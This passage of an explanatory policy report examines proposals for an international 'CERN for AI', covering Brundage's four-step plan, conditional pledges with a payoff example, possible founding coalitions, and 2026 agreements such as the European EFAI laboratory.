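| Did anyone have to give up a lead? | No | Yes, the United States | Only if the leading developers merge |
| Was the product useful in war or business? | Hardly | Decisively in war | In both |
| Could members check on each other? | They had little to check | Only with inspectors inside the Soviet Union | They can see large data centres but not training methods |
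| Who had the expertise? | Publicly funded scientists | Governments | Mostly companies |

If several medium-sized countries founded a new laboratory, no member would have to give up anything it already had, which was CERN's main advantage. A merger of the leading developers would be closer to the Baruch Plan, since the developer in the lead would have to trust the others before it knew whether they deserved it. The fact that private companies developed AI helps less than Brundage suggests, because a merger needs the consent of companies as well as governments.

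### Brundage's four steps

Brundage's sequence postpones the hardest concession. But the steps overlap in practice, and members would start negotiating the commercial terms of the later steps early.

1. **Secure chips and data centres.** Members jointly develop better-protected chips and data centres, aiming for level 5 on RAND's security scale.
2. **Joint safety work.** Companies test each other's models for faults, which they rarely do today. They use AI to automate some safety research and practise supervising it. Outside scientists study the newest models under guard. The companies also merge their separate rules for training larger models into one policy, after a public discussion of acceptable risk.
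3. **Pooled capability work.** Members choose one or a few systems to scale up and combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets. They repeat the safety tests whenever computing power or ability has grown by an agreed amount.
4. **Distribution.** The project spreads the benefits through remote access, weaker versions of the models and solutions to shared problems.

This order helps recruitment because members commit to very little in the first step. A company that helps design a safer chip gets the chip and reveals nothing about its models. By the third step, members will have had some time to see whether the others keep smaller promises. Brundage also proposes releasing useful products and research during the first two steps, so governments can show results for their spending.

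But members don't have to continue. A leading company could take the better security and leave before the third step, when it would have to share its methods. Brundage expects some "soft pressure" to combine, because the joint tests will show that some companies' systems are safer to scale up than others. That might persuade a company whose system does badly, but one whose system does well could just as easily conclude that it doesn't need the others.

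### Matched steps and conditional pledges

Brundage suggests two ways for members to get started, which they could combine. One is to increase commitments in turn. For example, company A sets aside 1% of its computing power for the project, company B does the same, A raises its share to 3%, and so on. If B stops matching, A has lost the use of a few per cent of its chips for a while and can take them back.

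This suits computing power better than secrets, because a company can withdraw its chips but can't take back a training method it has shared. Equal percentages can also be very unequal amounts. One per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 17,000 H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, while for a start-up it might be a few dozen.

The other method is a pledge that binds nobody until enough parties have signed, called an assurance contract. CERN's founders used something similar. Their convention could take effect only after seven countries had ratified it, and those seven had to include Switzerland, the host, and cover at least 75% of the budget. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of having to build an accelerator alone.

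### When the fifth state stays out

Suppose each of five states can pay 6 towards a project that works only if at least four pay. If it works, each payer receives 10, a net gain of 4. If only three pay, the project fails and each of them loses 6. Under a conditional pledge, nobody pays unless at least four have signed. The table gives one state's result for each choice.

| Other states that pay or sign | Pays without a pledge | Signs the pledge | Stays out, benefits for payers only | Stays out, benefits for everyone |
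|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | +4 | +4 | 0 | +10 |

If only payers benefit, a state never does worse by signing than by staying out, and it does better whenever at least three others sign. The pledge removes the risk of paying alone, so all five states have good reason to sign.

In the last column, by contrast, the project publishes its model, so a state that paid nothing also gains 10. Once four others have signed, the fifth gains 10 by staying out and only 4 by signing. Every state would therefore like to be the one that stays out, but if two of them do, the project fails.

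The members could require all five signatures, so a state that stayed out would get nothing. But four states can make a profit of 4 each without the fifth. If the fifth refuses, the others will be tempted to drop the requirement and go ahead, and the fifth probably knows this.

A more reliable remedy is to give payers something extra, such as votes, a data centre or earlier access to models. In this example the extra has to be worth more than 6, the full price of joining, and a few months' early access may not be worth that much. Licensing the model only to members would also solve the problem, but it conflicts with the open sharing that attracts many people to a CERN for AI. And if the project makes AI safer, no licence can stop outsiders from benefiting, so safety research is the work that governments are most likely to leave for others to fund.

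### What companies would gain or lose

Brundage gives four reasons for a company to join. It might prefer a joint project to harsh regulation or nationalisation, which could follow if the industry began to look reckless. Chipmakers, energy suppliers and builders could sell to the project. A company and its staff would gain prestige, and some people would think joining was right.

The second reason has the best evidence so far. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, seven European states launched a research laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in December 2026, with founding partners including AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German group. Both companies supply things that AI researchers need, and neither has a frontier model that the laboratory could make less valuable.

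Frontier developers have more to lose by joining, and the leader has the most to lose. If five companies pool their methods, the weakest gets four sets of better ideas, while the strongest mainly gives its own away. The leader's investors have paid for the chance that it will win. They would also want to know how the company would make money from what the members built together, a question Brundage leaves open. Antitrust law gives cautious company lawyers another reason to refuse.

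Governments can offer a leading developer faster permits and protection from spies, and they can also put developers that stay out at a disadvantage. Under the proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. A company that joined to avoid this restriction might comply with the agreement but hold back its best ideas.

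A pledge to pause if all the others do could help with companies that would like to slow down but fear losing ground. Hassabis's tentative support at Davos for a pause by all companies amounts to such a pledge, though it isn't legally binding. To make it binding, the companies would have to define a pause, choose someone to check compliance, and make sure the agreement was legal.

### Choosing the first members

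The choice of first members determines how much computing power the project starts with and who remains outside as a rival. The shares in the table are the Epoch AI figures given earlier.

| First members | Share of AI compute on their territory | Main rivals outside |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and allies | 72% in the United States, plus the allies' share | China |
| Bridge powers without the United States | At most 18%, much of it owned by American companies | The United States and China |
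| The United States, China and others | Most of the world's total | Smaller countries and secret projects |

**The United States and its allies.** After the Five Eyes countries, Brundage would bring in countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and then form some kind of partnership with the EU. This coalition could lead the field, but the American government has little reason to share a lead its companies already have. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

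Brundage, writing before most of this administration's AI policy was known, replied that Trump likes deals. A better reply is that American companies depend on allied suppliers. Four days before that summit speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). So Washington does cooperate when it needs something from its allies, but it has shown no sign of needing them to train a model.

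**Bridge powers without the United States.** Bridge powers have the clearest reason to join, since none can stay at the frontier alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". But they could spend tens of billions of euros on American chips and still end up behind.

Abecassis and colleagues answer that the investment would bring benefits even if the partnership never reached the frontier. It would still bring researchers home, build good datasets, give governments the skills to use AI well, and give members more influence over international rules. If AI progress stalled, members could use the computers for other national purposes. This is a fair argument for a modest project, but it is weaker for a frontier budget, because governments could get most of these benefits for far less money, and chips bought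 before a stall would lose their value within a few years.

The members would also remain exposed to American pressure. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the supply-chain declaration, expected Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign it too, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Germany and the Netherlands are also founders of EFAI. A government can belong to both, but one that relies on the United States for chips may hesitate to back a project that competes with American companies.

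**A coalition that includes China** would leave the smallest rival outside, but it would be the hardest to form. Each side would suspect the other of joining to learn its methods and then leaving. Brundage replies that most of the project needn't be secret, that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, and that China might join if outsiders could see that the first step had gone well. He doesn't think the question can wait long, partly because Taiwan is so important in making chips.

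His sequence would let China join parts of the second step, such as agreeing on tests for dangerous models, without seeing anyone's training methods. That is realistic and useful, but it is cooperation on safety between two rivals that both continue to build AI.

### If an outsider moves faster

A coalition that slows down for safety uses up its lead. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and halves its pace. An outsider that keeps going at the coalition's original pace catches up in two years. If the outsider goes 50% faster than that, it catches up in one year.

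Brundage gives several reasons to expect that a country outside the coalition would progress more slowly. The coalition would learn from researchers around the world but share only some of its own discoveries, so even an outsider with equal computing power would achieve less with it. Members could watch for secret projects by tracking chip sales or noticing when groups of scientists stop publishing. But his argument depends on a large international organisation keeping its methods secret, which he admits may prove unworkable.

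Chips are a more certain advantage for now. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was probably many years behind in making them (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He also said China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. If it succeeds, export controls will no longer slow China down.

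If an outsider did start to catch up, an American-led coalition could speed up again, offer the outsider membership or try to cut off its supplies. A coalition of bridge powers would have no lead to protect, because it would start behind two faster rivals. Brundage can't rule out that some abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, are dangerous no matter how far behind the builder is. If so, countries would need defences against them that work whether or not they lead in AI.

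### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments signed several agreements on AI in 2026, but most don't involve building anything together.

| Month | Agreement | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 countries, with China's backing | Cooperation and governance |
| September | AI safety channel | The United States and China | Warnings about AI risks |
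| November | San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Secure supply chains |
| December | EFAI | Seven European countries, with the European Commission | A shared research laboratory |

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders of the Chinese-backed organisation. Separately, 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for compulsory tests of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked like-minded countries to build AI together as well as govern it.

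The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety, but joint development isn't on the agenda. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covered the September agreement, but by mid-November a mechanism for reporting serious incidents was still not operating, according to VOA. Bessent said that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

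EFAI is the closest any group of governments has come to a CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it in Paris on 2 December to combine public computing power with private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a statement from the French president's office. The first phase should bring together more than €1 billion in resources, including about €800 million from private partners over five years as a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. The announcement does not specify how much of the private contribution is cash.

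The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running around the clock. If the chips were H100s, a year's supply would be worth about $200 million at $2 an hour, or a sixth of the estimated cost of the leading training run of 2026. It would be about 11 times what the EUROPA project is likely to get from EuroHPC. Libnanews points out that the contribution's usefulness will depend partly on whether researchers can get enough chips in one place for the most demanding experiments.

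The countries plan to pool their computing time through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body for shared digital projects that other states may join. The consortium would own the laboratory, a nonprofit company that would hire researchers, choose projects and allocate the chips. The laboratory would work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science rather than chatbots. This choice is sensible because the whole first phase has about a thirtieth of the budget that Juijn and colleagues propose for a frontier project.

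Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that taking part would give his country a voice in discussions about the future of European AI, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. Only members would get that voice, but other countries may still get the scientific results, because the founders favour open science, although they have not yet decided how to license the models. If they publish everything, a country that stays out will be like the fifth state in the example, and the founders will need other ways to persuade it to pay.

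At the same summit, eight European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, signed a joint pledge with the leaders of six countries. Mistral and ASML said they would develop computing infrastructure in Europe for training and running advanced models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Their plan is separate from EFAI, which expects to begin work and announce more contributors in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, its founders have to create both legal bodies, choose a director and firmly commit the computing time they are considering.
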